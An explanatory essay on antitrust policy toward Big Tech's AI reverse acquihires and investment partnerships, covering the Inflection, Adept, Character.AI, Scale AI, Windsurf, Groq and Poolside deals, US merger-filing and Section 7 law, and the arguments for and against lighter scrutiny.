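# Should Big Tech's AI acquihires and investment partnerships face lighter antitrust scrutiny?

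## How the deals work and which merger rules they meet

Antitrust law lets competition authorities review company acquisitions and stop those that would weaken competition. When a technology company buys a startup mainly for its employees (an acquihire), the authorities treat the purchase like any other because the buyer also gets the startup's assets and legal structure (Hutchinson, 2026). Since 2024, several of the largest technology companies have obtained artificial intelligence (AI) teams through reverse acquihires, in which a large firm hires a startup's key people and licenses its technology, or buys a minority stake, without buying the company. Lawyers, economists and officials disagree about how much of merger law applies to these deals and how strictly authorities should apply it.

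### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with its deal with Inflection AI, a two-year-old company with about seventy employees, a chatbot called Pi and a valuation of $4 billion. Two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, moved to Microsoft and took nearly the whole team with them. According to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman, 2026), Microsoft paid Inflection about $620 million for a non-exclusive licence, which let Inflection keep using its technology and license it to others, and about $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* put the promise at $33 million. Its headline figure came from an insider and also included pay packages.

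*Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, contains the fullest list of the contracts. Besides the job offers, the licence and the promise not to sue, Microsoft enlarged its existing line of credit to Inflection and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also agreed to lend some of its new employees back to Inflection temporarily to provide technical support.

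The parts of these deals depend on one another. Engineers who leave take their knowledge with them, but the code and models they built belong to their old employer. Competition on the Merits' newsletter article *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* explains that a team therefore needs a licence to continue its work. A company that loses its staff to a single rival may also have grounds to sue. Inflection's shareholders also signed the waiver, which ruled out claims from them.

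Microsoft told the CMA that it did not buy the company behind Pi because it had already built Copilot and so had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest gain. Fast Company's source said that those in the first funding round were to receive $1.50 for every dollar invested, and those in the June 2023 round $1.10. According to an internal document, buying back shares was expected to cost $380 million, more than half of what Microsoft paid the company. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) calls the payment in such deals a "cloaked payoff" to investors. That description fits much of the money, but the licence also had some value of its own, because it let Microsoft sell access to Inflection's model through its Azure cloud service.

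Staff who move get a job, and senior staff get much more. Suleyman's package, for example, included Microsoft stock that vests over ten years. The outcome is less predictable for staff who stay behind. Fridman reports that their shares in the startup often become worthless and that they are left in a company without leaders or direction. Hardly anyone was left at Inflection, which appointed a new chief executive and turned from consumers to business customers.

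### The deals that followed

*Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) traces what happened to the startups in the first five deals below, up to the second half of 2025. The main source for the two Nvidia deals is *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026).

| Deal | Payment | People who moved | The startup afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, March 2024 | About $620m licence, $30m waiver | Nearly all of about 70 staff | Licenses its technology to businesses |
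| Amazon–Adept, June 2024 | $25m licence; at least $330m in all | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Four employees in August 2025 |
| Google–Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7bn, with a non-exclusive licence | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Remaining staff own it; it no longer develops its own models |
| Meta–Scale AI, June 2025 | About $14.3bn for 49% | Chief executive and a few top researchers | Still operating; cut 200 jobs in July 2025 |
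| Google–Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4bn, with a non-exclusive licence | Founders and core technical team | Cognition, another AI startup, bought it within days |
| Nvidia–Groq, December 2025 | Reported at $20bn and at $17bn, with a non-exclusive licence | Founder, other leaders and top engineers | Independent; valued at $3.5bn in August 2026 |
| Nvidia–Poolside, August 2026 | $6bn non-exclusive licence, $1bn investment | Job offers to 109 staff; the three founders stay | Independent; valued at $12bn before the new investment |

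Deals under this label have had quite different outcomes. At Adept the licence fee was a small part of the total, and almost nothing remained of the company a year later. At Character.AI the money bought out investors, but the remaining employees also received cash and shares. Windsurf's other 250 employees did not know what would happen to them until Cognition agreed to buy the company. OpenAI had earlier tried to buy the whole of Windsurf at a valuation of $3 billion, and Google paid most of that amount for a licence and a fraction of the staff.

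Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, has survived in better shape. It appointed new leaders and raised more money, some of it from Nvidia. Investors this August valued the continuing company at less than a fifth of the reported $20 billion, which roughly indicates how much of Groq's value lay in what Nvidia obtained. Poolside, which develops AI models for programming, differs most from the Inflection pattern because its founders are staying. In a letter to investors, Poolside insists that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" and promises them the whole $6 billion by the end of 2027.

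### Investment partnerships

In an investment partnership, a large firm buys a minority stake in an AI developer without taking its team, under a deal that also covers cloud computing, revenue sharing or access to models. The best known is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2019. By the time of the CMA's Inflection decision, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had built OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI later gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the terms that the CMA reviewed in 2025 left Microsoft with a right of first refusal on new computing capacity and an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions.

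Amazon and Google have each invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and both supply it with cloud computing. Anthropic kept its founders and researchers, and OpenAI likewise did not have to give up its own to Microsoft.

The competition concern with a reverse acquihire is that the buyer may remove a rival by hiring away most of its staff. In a partnership, the developer keeps building models, and the concern is whether its investor can influence what it does, or whom it buys from and sells to. Meta's deal with Scale AI falls between the two. Meta took a large stake and hired the chief executive, but Scale kept most of its staff and business.

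### Premerger notification

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies to report large acquisitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and to wait before closing them. Congress passed it because separating two merged companies is much harder than keeping them apart. Fridman notes that before the Act, companies often had to sell acquired businesses more than five years after the merger.

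1. The parties work out whether the deal is of a kind that the Act covers. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* lists three: acquisitions of assets, of voting securities, and of interests that give control of an unincorporated business such as a partnership.
2. They work out its value. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million, as Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026) reports. Above a second, higher figure the size of the deal alone is enough to require a filing, unless an exemption applies. Between the two figures, the parties' own sales and assets must also be large enough.
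3. If the deal qualifies, they file and wait, normally for up to thirty days. An agency that wants to look further can issue a "second request" for documents, which prolongs the wait.
4. When the waiting period ends the parties may close, unless the agency has gone to court to stop them or has negotiated changes.

The companies say reverse acquihires fall outside the Act at the first step because they have acquired nothing of the kind it covers. Size would not exempt these deals, since every deal in the table exceeds the 2026 threshold, although Adept's licence fee alone would not.

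Employees are not property, and hiring them transfers no shares. Their knowledge is harder to classify. The agencies have usually measured assets from company accounts, which record machinery and land much better than they record a research team's know-how. Fridman argues that the agencies could and should count know-how as an asset, but no court has established this for a reverse acquihire.

The agencies' 2017 guidelines treat an exclusive licence, in which the owner gives up its own use of the technology or its right to license it to others, much like a sale. They normally don't treat a non-exclusive licence this way, because the owner keeps those rights, but they make an exception if the licence is exclusive in practice. One could argue that Microsoft's licence from Inflection meets that exception because Inflection changed its business after its staff left, but the licence did not stop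 Inflection from selling the same technology elsewhere.

Whether buying a minority stake requires a merger filing depends largely on whether the buyer gets voting securities, which are, roughly, shares that let their holder vote for a company's directors. Even a purchase as large as Meta's $14.3 billion investment, more than a hundred times the current threshold, would not require a filing if the shares carried no votes. Converting such shares into voting shares later may require one.

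Under an FTC rule, the agencies may disregard a structure that the parties adopted to avoid a merger filing and look at the substance of the deal. They have seldom used the rule. In 2019 they accused Canon and Toshiba of disguising the sale of a Toshiba subsidiary. Canon had paid $6 billion for a single non-voting share, while a company created to hold the voting shares bought all of them for $900. The two firms settled for $5 million. The rule is harder to apply to AI deals, because the hiring and the licence serve purposes besides avoiding a filing. The FTC has said only that it is examining whether some of these deals broke the rule.

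### Section 7 applies without a filing

The HSR Act governs when companies must notify the authorities of a deal, but the deal's legality depends on Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bans acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". Section 7 applies to acquisitions of any size, whether or not the authorities were notified. In January 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said the agency can examine talent deals even if nobody filed a notification, Bloomberg Law reports.

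It does require an acquisition of stock or assets, so a company that hired people one by one might also escape it. But courts have read "assets" broadly. In 1981 a federal appeals court saw little reason to exempt patents, since a patent is a form of property. A deal that combines a licence with a mass hiring therefore gives the authorities more grounds for a challenge than hiring alone.

Section 7 calls for a prediction, and NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, reviews the main cases in *Reverse Acquihires and Section 7's Predictive Framework* (2026). The Supreme Court held in *Brown Shoe* that Congress was concerned with probabilities, so an authority need not prove that harm is certain. In *General Dynamics*, the Court looked past a coal producer's sales figures because its reserves were depleted or already committed, and it could no longer compete as strongly as those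 figures suggested. NAAG reverses this reasoning to argue that a startup with few sales may matter more than its market share implies, if its people and research could have made it a serious rival. An appeals court accepted a related idea in *Illumina* in 2023, when it recognised competition among developers of cancer tests, most of which were not yet on sale. These cases don't make a reverse acquihire unlawful in itself, and the authority still has to show what the startup would probably have become.

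The Competition on the Merits article rejects the idea that these deals escape review, but concedes that skipping the filing gives the buyer two advantages. The buyer can close at once, and the authorities must then challenge a completed deal. The test is formally the same, but the article argues that judges who can see what happened after a deal tend to want evidence of actual harm and are less willing to act on a forecast.

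### Three meanings of lighter scrutiny

People who call for lighter scrutiny may want any of three things, and they need not want all of them.

Lighter scrutiny could mean requiring no advance notification. Large firms already act as if reverse acquihires need no filing, so the proposal is to confirm this, perhaps by stating that hiring combined with a non-exclusive licence never requires one. Section 7 of the Clayton Act would still apply after the deal.

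Lighter scrutiny could also mean a faster review. The Justice Department has moved this way for mergers in general. Law360's *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option* describes a narrower form of second request and a model timetable, both introduced in 2026. But a reverse acquihire that goes unreported today has no review before closing to speed up, so even a two-week review would increase scrutiny.

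The third is a more lenient test of harm. An authority would need stronger evidence that the startup would have become a rival, or would give more weight to what its team could achieve with a large firm's computing power. This would change which deals are lawful, whereas the other two would change only how soon the authorities learn of a deal and how long they spend reviewing it.

A startup founder who fears a long wait could support a two-week review but still oppose a more lenient test, because the founder may one day have to compete with the buyer. Someone who thinks most of these deals are harmless could accept compulsory notification as long as the authorities had to meet a high standard of proof. But if Competition on the Merits is right about how judges treat completed deals, dropping advance notification means accepting, in practice, part of a more lenient test.

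## The case for lighter scrutiny: speed, startup exits and competition with China

In March 2026 the US antitrust agencies asked the public whether their merger filing rules adequately cover reverse acquihires and licensing agreements. A federal court had just struck down an expanded filing form because the FTC had not shown that its benefits outweighed its costs, and the agencies were planning a new one. Many of the arguments for lighter scrutiny come from trade associations and think tanks that replied. They mainly argue that companies should remain free to make these deals without notifying the agencies in advance.

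### Speed

A large firm can put a team to work within weeks of a reverse acquihire, while an ordinary merger can take months or years, according to *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* from the American Action Forum, a US think tank. The forum thinks speed matters especially in AI because competitors quickly replace the leading firms. Competition on the Merits says fast closing and integration "might be the difference between competitive life and death".

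Leads in AI are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was released for download in November 2026, it matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. A thirty-day wait would take up almost half of such a lead, and a six-month investigation would last longer than the lead itself.

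Most filings delay a deal by about a month. The FTC estimates that preparing the current form takes 37 hours on average, according to NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses. The long delays come with a second request for information. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre in Oregon, calculates that an average of 2.7% of filings received one between fiscal years 2004 and 2024.

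The biggest AI deals would probably draw second requests much more often than that, because they involve dominant buyers and billions of dollars. So the deals that would lose the most time are also the ones the agencies have most reason to examine. A defender of lighter scrutiny could reply that a long investigation does damage even if it ends in approval, because engineers can take other jobs while they wait. That is a good argument for faster review, but a weaker one for requiring no notification.

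### Freedom to change jobs

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of technology firms, defends the deals as ordinary job moves. Its *Hiring is Not a Merger* argues that founders and employees have a right to change employers, and that treating their moves as corporate consolidation would set a dangerous precedent. In support, ICLE cites the Clayton Act, which states that human labour is "not a commodity or article of commerce". An employer can only make offers, which each worker is free to refuse.

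The deals may also give workers more freedom. In its comments to the agencies, CCIA (2026) points out that startups typically release departing staff from non-compete clauses. It also cites research in which enforcing such clauses reduced patenting by 16–19%. The benefit is smaller in California, which has long refused to enforce most non-competes.

Engine, a startup advocacy group, is more worried about how the agencies would draft a new rule. Engine's *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules* warns that a broad definition could catch startups' everyday hiring and licensing, and could hurt startups more than large firms. CCIA adds that a filing system needs thresholds that companies can check in advance, and that they can't check in advance whether a group of employees forms the "core" of a business.

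The trouble with this defence is that the two companies negotiate a reverse acquihire together, so it is more than a series of individual decisions. Ryan Quillian, a lawyer at Covington & Burling, spoke of "coordinated hiring" at a panel on the subject, according to Cornerstone Research. ProMarket argues that antitrust usually treats employment as a harmless arrangement between a buyer and a supplier, so it can miss cases where a firm absorbs a competitor by hiring its team.

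A fairly simple way to address Engine's worry about breadth is to apply the rule only when the startup or its investors receive more than the current filing threshold. Ordinary hiring does not involve a nine-figure payment to the old employer, so this limit would leave almost all everyday hiring and licensing alone.

Defenders also say that acquihired staff can leave. Competition on the Merits notes that they quit at much higher rates than other workers, which gives rivals another chance to hire them. CCIA uses similar evidence to argue that buyers need deals focused on talent, because staff often leave after an ordinary acquisition. These two defences are in tension, because if reverse acquihires are better at keeping people, rivals have less chance of hiring them. Pay such as Suleyman's ten-year stock package also makes leaving expensive.

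### A way out for startups

Founders and investors put years and money into a startup hoping to eventually sell their shares. Engine cites an analysis of roughly 12,000 startup exits between 2002 and 2020, in which 61% of the companies were acquired, 35% failed and 4% listed on a stock exchange. Supporters of lighter scrutiny argue that investors will fund fewer startups if selling becomes harder. NetChoice adds that acquihires move skilled people out of failing ventures and preserve work that would otherwise be lost.

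The argument is most persuasive for AI developers that cannot pay for their next model. Poolside's founders told shareholders that late in 2025 they had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a large cluster of AI chips. They missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (Kwon, 2026), a Korean report based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Nvidia's licence payment then gave investors a return that Poolside might not have earned on its own. Poolside's valuation showed that it was far from worthless, but a model developer without enough chips can fall behind quickly.

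Notification would have delayed this exit but not prevented it, and a court could have taken Poolside's weakness into account, much as the Supreme Court did with the coal producer in *General Dynamics*. Engine's figures also mostly cover companies that found buyers in the ordinary way, and many startup sales are too small to require a filing.

Others object to the kind of exit these deals provide. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that employees who stay behind often miss out on the gains. She expects this to make talented people less willing to join startups and to leave fewer early employees with the money to found companies. FTC Commissioner Mark Meador worries that if investors expect the best price from a dominant firm, they will back inventions that suit dominant firms (quoted in MLex,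 2026). He argues that a sale to a company that doesn't lead the market would often raise fewer concerns.

Engine replies that when officials make ordinary acquisitions slow and uncertain, startups will take whatever exits remain. If so, the more direct remedy would be faster review of ordinary acquisitions, in which employees with shares normally get paid along with the founders.

### Enforcement restraint

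ICLE's *Acquihires and Antitrust* makes the most general case for leaving these deals alone. It argues that transfers of talent change a market too briefly to raise concerns under Section 7, and that their harms are too speculative for the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. When conduct is new, harm is uncertain and enforcement is expensive, agencies often do better to hold back.

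ICLE's *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories* compares today's debate with an earlier one about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant firm buys a young rival to shut it down. Researchers found evidence of such deals in the drug industry but much less in digital markets, and ICLE complains that regulators became suspicious of large technology acquisitions anyway.

One argument against new filing requirements is that they would fall mostly on harmless deals. ICLE notes that the agencies challenged 34 of the 2,031 deals that companies reported in fiscal 2024, or 1.7%. New requirements may also discourage some good deals, and nobody can count deals that companies never propose. CCIA adds that the FTC examined more than 600 unreported acquisitions by five large technology companies and did not find systemic harm. However, the FTC's study mostly described the number, size and terms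 of the deals, so it is weak evidence that they were harmless.

The low challenge rate can also support the case against lighter scrutiny. If the agencies let more than 98% of reported deals through, filing is not much of an obstacle for a buyer whose deal raises no competition concerns. And as NAAG's review showed, applying Section 7 unavoidably involves some speculation about nascent competitors, young firms that could become serious rivals.

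ICLE wants the agencies to show that specific deals caused harm before they require filings. Such evidence is hard to gather about deals that nobody has to report, but the FTC can order companies to hand over information for a study. American Action Forum suggests that the FTC do this first and then issue guidance. The forum accepts that enforcement may prove necessary, provided that the agencies look at the facts of each case and the effect on consumers. ICLE also accepts that the agencies can and should be able to challenge a deal under Section 7 if its licence is non-exclusive only on paper.

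### Computing power and capital

Investment partnerships with large cloud providers can give young companies the chips and money needed to train a leading model, which most could not find on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such a backer, and Poolside's lost cluster is an example of what can happen to a developer without one. CCIA notes that in a January 2025 study, FTC staff acknowledged that such partnerships could promote investment and innovation.

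Siegel Singh objects that the same few firms already control much of the cloud computing, chips, models and software that newcomers need, so tying up one layer can hold back the others. Investment from a competitor can also drive customers away. After Meta invested in Scale AI, which prepares training data, OpenAI and Scale's largest customer, Google, stopped using its services because they feared their confidential information would reach Meta.

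But a partnership need not have this effect. Anthropic, for example, has two investors that compete in cloud computing. The benefit comes from the money and the chips, while most of the risk comes from exclusive terms or access to a rival's information. An authority could therefore restrict both and still allow the investment.

### National competitiveness

Many people argue that regulation should not slow American AI companies down in a race with China, but fewer have applied the argument to these deals. CCIA does so most directly. In opposing notification, it describes US leadership in AI as contested and cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for the finding that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation,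 a think tank, also opposes new filings for acquihires and licences, partly because the administration must "ensure U.S. leadership in AI".

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review investigations from the previous administration to ensure that they do not "unduly burden AI innovation", and to consider changing or dropping existing orders that do. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft* (2025) expected Microsoft to benefit. The law firms Reed Smith and Mintz (2025) focused on consumer protection, including cases about misleading claims for AI products.

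The instruction on investigations gives these deals little protection. It concerns inquiries that began before January 2025, and four of the seven deals in the table came later. The current administration has also started new inquiries. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department has asked Nvidia for information about the deal. Nvidia's spokesperson defended it as "the American system working as designed", citing innovation, entrepreneurs and consumers but not China. Stanciuc observes that the spokesperson defended the outcome but did not explain why the companies chose the deal's structure.

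The Poolside deal is more clearly connected to China. Nvidia plans to have about a hundred of Poolside's engineers work on Nemotron, its family of open-weight models. Kwon interprets the investment as a response to China's growing influence in open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that the spread of an open ecosystem would decide American leadership in AI.

The United States is behind China in open-weight models. Raschka scored models on a common scale and measured how much earlier a closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. American companies lead in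 closed models, and their lead may be larger than these figures suggest because companies can have better models that they have not released. The argument about competition with China therefore has some force for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models. It is harder to apply to Character.AI's chatbots, and a comparison of models cannot show whether Groq's chip designers were needed to compete with a Chinese rival.

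It is less clear how much capability the deals add. Those in the table moved teams from smaller Western companies to larger American ones, and none took people from a Chinese competitor. A move can still make a team more productive, as may be true for Poolside's engineers, who had lost their chips. The non-exclusive licence also helps, because Nvidia can use Poolside's software while Poolside keeps it. Groq's engineers were already designing chips for an American company, so the national gain from that deal depends on whether they achieve more at Nvidia.

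Review would probably have delayed the Poolside deal only modestly. The normal thirty-day wait would have ended in the autumn, and it is about a third of the time by which Kimi trails the frontier. A six-month investigation would have been a serious delay, about twice that lag. But filing also serves national security. ITIF points out that companies that must notify the antitrust agencies of deals in applied AI and certain other critical technologies must also send the filing to the Department of War. When a deal needs no filing, the department does not get such a notice.

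Siegel Singh uses the national argument against lighter scrutiny, arguing that dominant firms that gather talent and ideas for their own advantage slow the whole field and harm the country. Meador likewise expects easy sales to dominant firms to produce more incremental inventions and fewer radical ones. Dina counts three such deals by Nvidia alone, including one worth about $900 million with the hardware startup Enfabrica.

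Raschka's comparison gives this view some support. He measures both gaps using closed models from Anthropic, which took money from Amazon and Google but remained a separate company. One successful company is not enough to prove the view, and Anthropic's history is also an argument for investment partnerships.

Defenders can answer that Nvidia lets anyone download Nemotron, so a better version would help independent companies too. That is a real benefit as long as Nvidia keeps releasing the weights. But Nvidia has also tried developing open models in a way that doesn't require anyone to change employers. Kwon reports that in March 2026 it formed a coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity and others to share data, expertise and computing power.

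## The case that the deals avoid merger review

Critics of reverse acquihires argue that the buyer gets the same team and technology it would have gotten through a merger, but avoids merger notification because the startup still exists as a company. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic US senators, called the deals "de facto mergers" in a February letter to the Justice Department and the FTC. They asked the agencies to look closely at Meta's, Google's and Nvidia's recent deals and to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law.

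The critics' argument depends on what the startup can still do after the deal. In a March letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote that Nvidia had acquired Groq "in all but name". Other chip companies may still license Groq's designs, but many of the engineers who would have improved them now work for Nvidia, so the senators expect a licence to become less valuable. They also noted that OpenAI had reportedly held talks about using Groq's chips for some of its work, and that the talks ended after the Nvidia deal.

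Officials from both parties share the suspicion. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (Sokler and Barron, 2026) traces it to 2021, when Rohit Chopra, then a Democratic FTC commissioner, raised concerns about deals built to avoid review. Competition on the Merits also lists Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, among the critics. Under President Trump, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was checking that the deals "are not an attempt to get around" merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). A day earlier, Commissioner Meador had warned companies against "creative deal structures", Bloomberg Law reported. WilmerHale quotes him describing the hiring of talent to keep it from rivals as "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

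Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, told Godoy of Reuters in March that conduct apparently aimed at avoiding review was "more of a red flag" to him than a deal that went through it. He added that the department could end its review early if a deal raised no concerns. A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official went further, saying that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

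Companies rarely discuss their motives in public, so the suspicion that they structure deals to avoid merger review is hard to prove. The most direct evidence concerns Meta and Scale AI. Broughman and colleagues cite a New York Times report that executives at both companies chose the deal's structure because they worried about attracting regulators' attention. Scale was also to pay out $12.8 billion of Meta's roughly $14 billion as a dividend, so most of the money would go to Scale's shareholders, as it would in an ordinary acquisition.

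The big investment partnerships also went unreported, but for more technical reasons. OpenAI was not a corporation, and an investor in a non-corporate entity has to file only if it gains a right to at least half of the entity's profits, or at least half of its assets if it dissolves. Amazon and Google reportedly took non-voting shares in Anthropic. In their January 2025 study, FTC staff compared these partnerships with earlier efforts by large technology firms to avoid reporting deals, but did not assess the partnerships' effect on competition.

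### Whether strict enforcement produced the deals

*No Exit*, a law review article by Broughman and two other law professors, tries to explain why reverse acquihires appeared when they did. It reports that US agencies challenged only three startup acquisitions between 2012 and 2019, but fourteen between 2020 and 2023. The professors got these figures by having ChatGPT's Deep Research tool read every press release from 2011 to 2024 in which either agency announced a merger enforcement action, and pick out the deals that involved a startup. A research assistant repeated the work for four of those years as a check. The article's table, which starts in 2011, gives five challenges through 2019. As a share of all significant merger investigations, startup cases rose from 2.0% to 15.2%.

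A few misclassified press releases would not erase an increase of that size, but the numbers are small and cover every industry. The deals counted include Procter & Gamble's bid for a razor company and Sanofi's for a drug. The increase also began before President Biden took office, with cases against Procter & Gamble and Visa in late 2020.

Many startups that can't sell themselves don't list on a stock exchange either. The professors explain that a buyer may pay more than public investors would, and that the market for new listings comes and goes. Listing is also less appealing when antitrust makes it harder to use the new shares to buy other companies. As a result, many startups stayed private, and large firms found ways to get their technology and staff without a merger. The evidence for this last step is mostly timing and individual cases. Google's $23 billion offer for the cybersecurity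 firm Wiz, for example, collapsed in July 2024 amid antitrust worries. The two companies agreed on $32 billion the following March, reportedly because they expected a friendlier review under President Trump.

This account supports Engine's argument that enforcers drove startups towards these deals, but critics can also cite it as evidence that the companies responded to the law by finding a way around it.

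The professors accept much of both. They object to measures that burdened harmless deals. From February 2021 to February 2025, for example, the agencies stopped ending waiting periods early. In 2017, companies had asked for early termination in 76% of eligible deals, and the agencies had granted 79% of the requests. But Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein write in a summary for ProMarket that the agencies should also seek significant fines from companies that evade the filing rules.

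Ferguson takes a similar position. PYMNTS reports that he has suggested the Biden administration's aggressive policy encouraged these deals, but he does not accept that as a reason to continue them. In June, he told MLex (2026), "You don't need to do this anymore," and promised not to hold up lawful deals.

Companies have not accepted his offer. The last four deals in the table, including the three largest, came after the change of administration. If fear of President Biden's enforcers had been the main cause, such deals should have become rarer or smaller. Buyers may doubt that the friendlier treatment will last, or they may value the structure for other reasons, such as speed. Either way, faster review of ordinary mergers may not be enough to bring these deals back into the merger system.

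### Review without a filing

Former FTC commissioner Josh Wright argues in *Competition on the Merits* that this account is mostly wrong. He says the agencies have watched startup deals for decades and that President Biden's enforcers did no more about mergers than their predecessors. But he offers no count of startup cases to compare with the one in *No Exit*, so *No Exit* has the better evidence on the narrower question of startup deals.

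His argument about the agencies' powers is stronger. An agency that hears of an unreported deal can investigate it, ask a court to block it temporarily, or sue after it closes. Competition on the Merits expresses confidence that officials examined the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals, and that some buyers contacted the agencies first. On this view, the buyer can close early and a court will expect proof of actual harm, but the deal can still be challenged.

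The newsletter's main example is *FTC v. Meta*. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, as Meta was then called, over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC had investigated the Instagram deal in 2012 and let it proceed. The case shows that an agency can sue over a deal years after it closes, even one it has already reviewed.

It also shows how the delay can weaken a challenge. The complaints quoted an email about buying young rivals in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time". But by the trial, Meta's services had come to resemble TikTok and YouTube, and in November 2025 the judge rejected the FTC's claim that personal social networking was a separate market. NAAG points out that this later convergence does not show what was likely when Facebook bought Instagram, or what Instagram would have become on its own.

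*FTC v. Meta* is an imperfect test of reverse acquihires, however. The FTC accused Meta of maintaining a monopoly, so the court did not rule on what an acquisition was likely to do, which is the question under Section 7. An agency that sued within months would also have fresher evidence. In 2014, for example, a federal court found that Bazaarvoice, which ran product reviews for online shops, had violated Section 7 by buying its rival PowerReviews, even though the deal had already closed. But AI markets can change a great deal in a single year, so even a fairly prompt lawsuit could run into the problem the FTC had with Meta.

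Wright concedes most of the critics' case. The inquiries into these deals show that they do not escape review altogether. The more careful complaint is that a buyer can choose a contract that delays a challenge and makes it harder. Wright agrees, and he calls this advantage "valuable", denying only that it amounts to evasion.

Ferguson told MLex that completed deals can be hard to unwind, but that the FTC has become better at finding these deals early and asking for information before they close. That reduces the buyer's advantage, as long as the FTC hears about the deal in time.

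Wright replies that a reverse acquihire should be easier to undo than a merger because the companies have combined only people, not physical assets. This seems doubtful. A court could cancel a licence or order Meta to sell its shares in Scale, but it could hardly order engineers to return to their old employer, and in Adept's case little of that employer was left.

### The anti-avoidance rule

The FTC uses a "but for" test to decide whether a deal falls under the rule it used against Canon and Toshiba. The question is whether the parties would have chosen this form without a duty to file and wait. Broughman and colleagues think that is unlikely for reverse acquihires, but Competition on the Merits answers "unequivocally yes" for most of them.

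Some facts support the newsletter. A company that only wants a team has good reason to leave behind the startup's debts, legal liabilities and unwanted products, as Microsoft did with Inflection's chatbot. But the two benefits Wright himself emphasises exist because nobody files for merger review. If companies choose the structure for those benefits, they would fail the test. Their motives probably differ from deal to deal, and emails and board papers would be the best evidence.

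Even then, an agency would still have to show that the HSR Act covers the substance of the deal, since the rule makes it apply the Act to that substance. In Groq's case, the substance would be a licence and a group of new employees, so the agency would have to persuade a court that these together amount to an acquisition of assets.

The penalties for failing to file are small next to the deals. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 for each day of violation. At that rate, a penalty running from the announcement of the Groq deal on 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026 would come to about $18 million, roughly a thousandth of the reported price. Repeat offenders can face larger penalties. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR over a series of alleged filing violations and put the maximum penalty at more than $650 million. But a ruling that reverse acquihires need a filing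 would matter much more than the fine for a single deal, because later buyers would have to wait before closing.

### Whether a team and a licence count as assets

Section 7 also requires an acquisition of stock or assets. At an American Bar Association panel in May 2026, Ryan Quillian, a lawyer who used to work at the FTC, doubted that many of these deals meet that requirement. According to *Acquihires and Labor Markets* (McKee and Alhorr, 2026), his reasons were that often no voting shares or assets change hands, and the licence is not exclusive. He also saw little hope in the alternatives, arguing that the harm is too speculative for the Sherman Act and that courts doubt the FTC's own statute reaches much further than the other antitrust laws.

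Quillian's doubts apply to some deals more than others. He thought the senators were wrong to rely on the agencies' guideline about partial ownership, because the buyers had acquired no voting securities. That objection is reasonable for Groq, but Meta bought 49% of Scale AI. Section 7 covers stock purchases, so an agency would find it easier to show that the Meta deal was an acquisition. Nvidia's $1 billion investment in Poolside may also qualify as one.

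For the other deals, much depends on whether the licence is exclusive in practice. In 2023 the FTC sued to stop Sanofi from licensing a drug from Maze Therapeutics under a licence that was exclusive by its terms, and Sanofi dropped the deal before a court ruled. An agency could plausibly argue that Adept's licence is exclusive in practice because nobody else would want the technology without the team. That is harder to argue for Poolside, whose founders are staying, or for Groq, which has attracted new investment.

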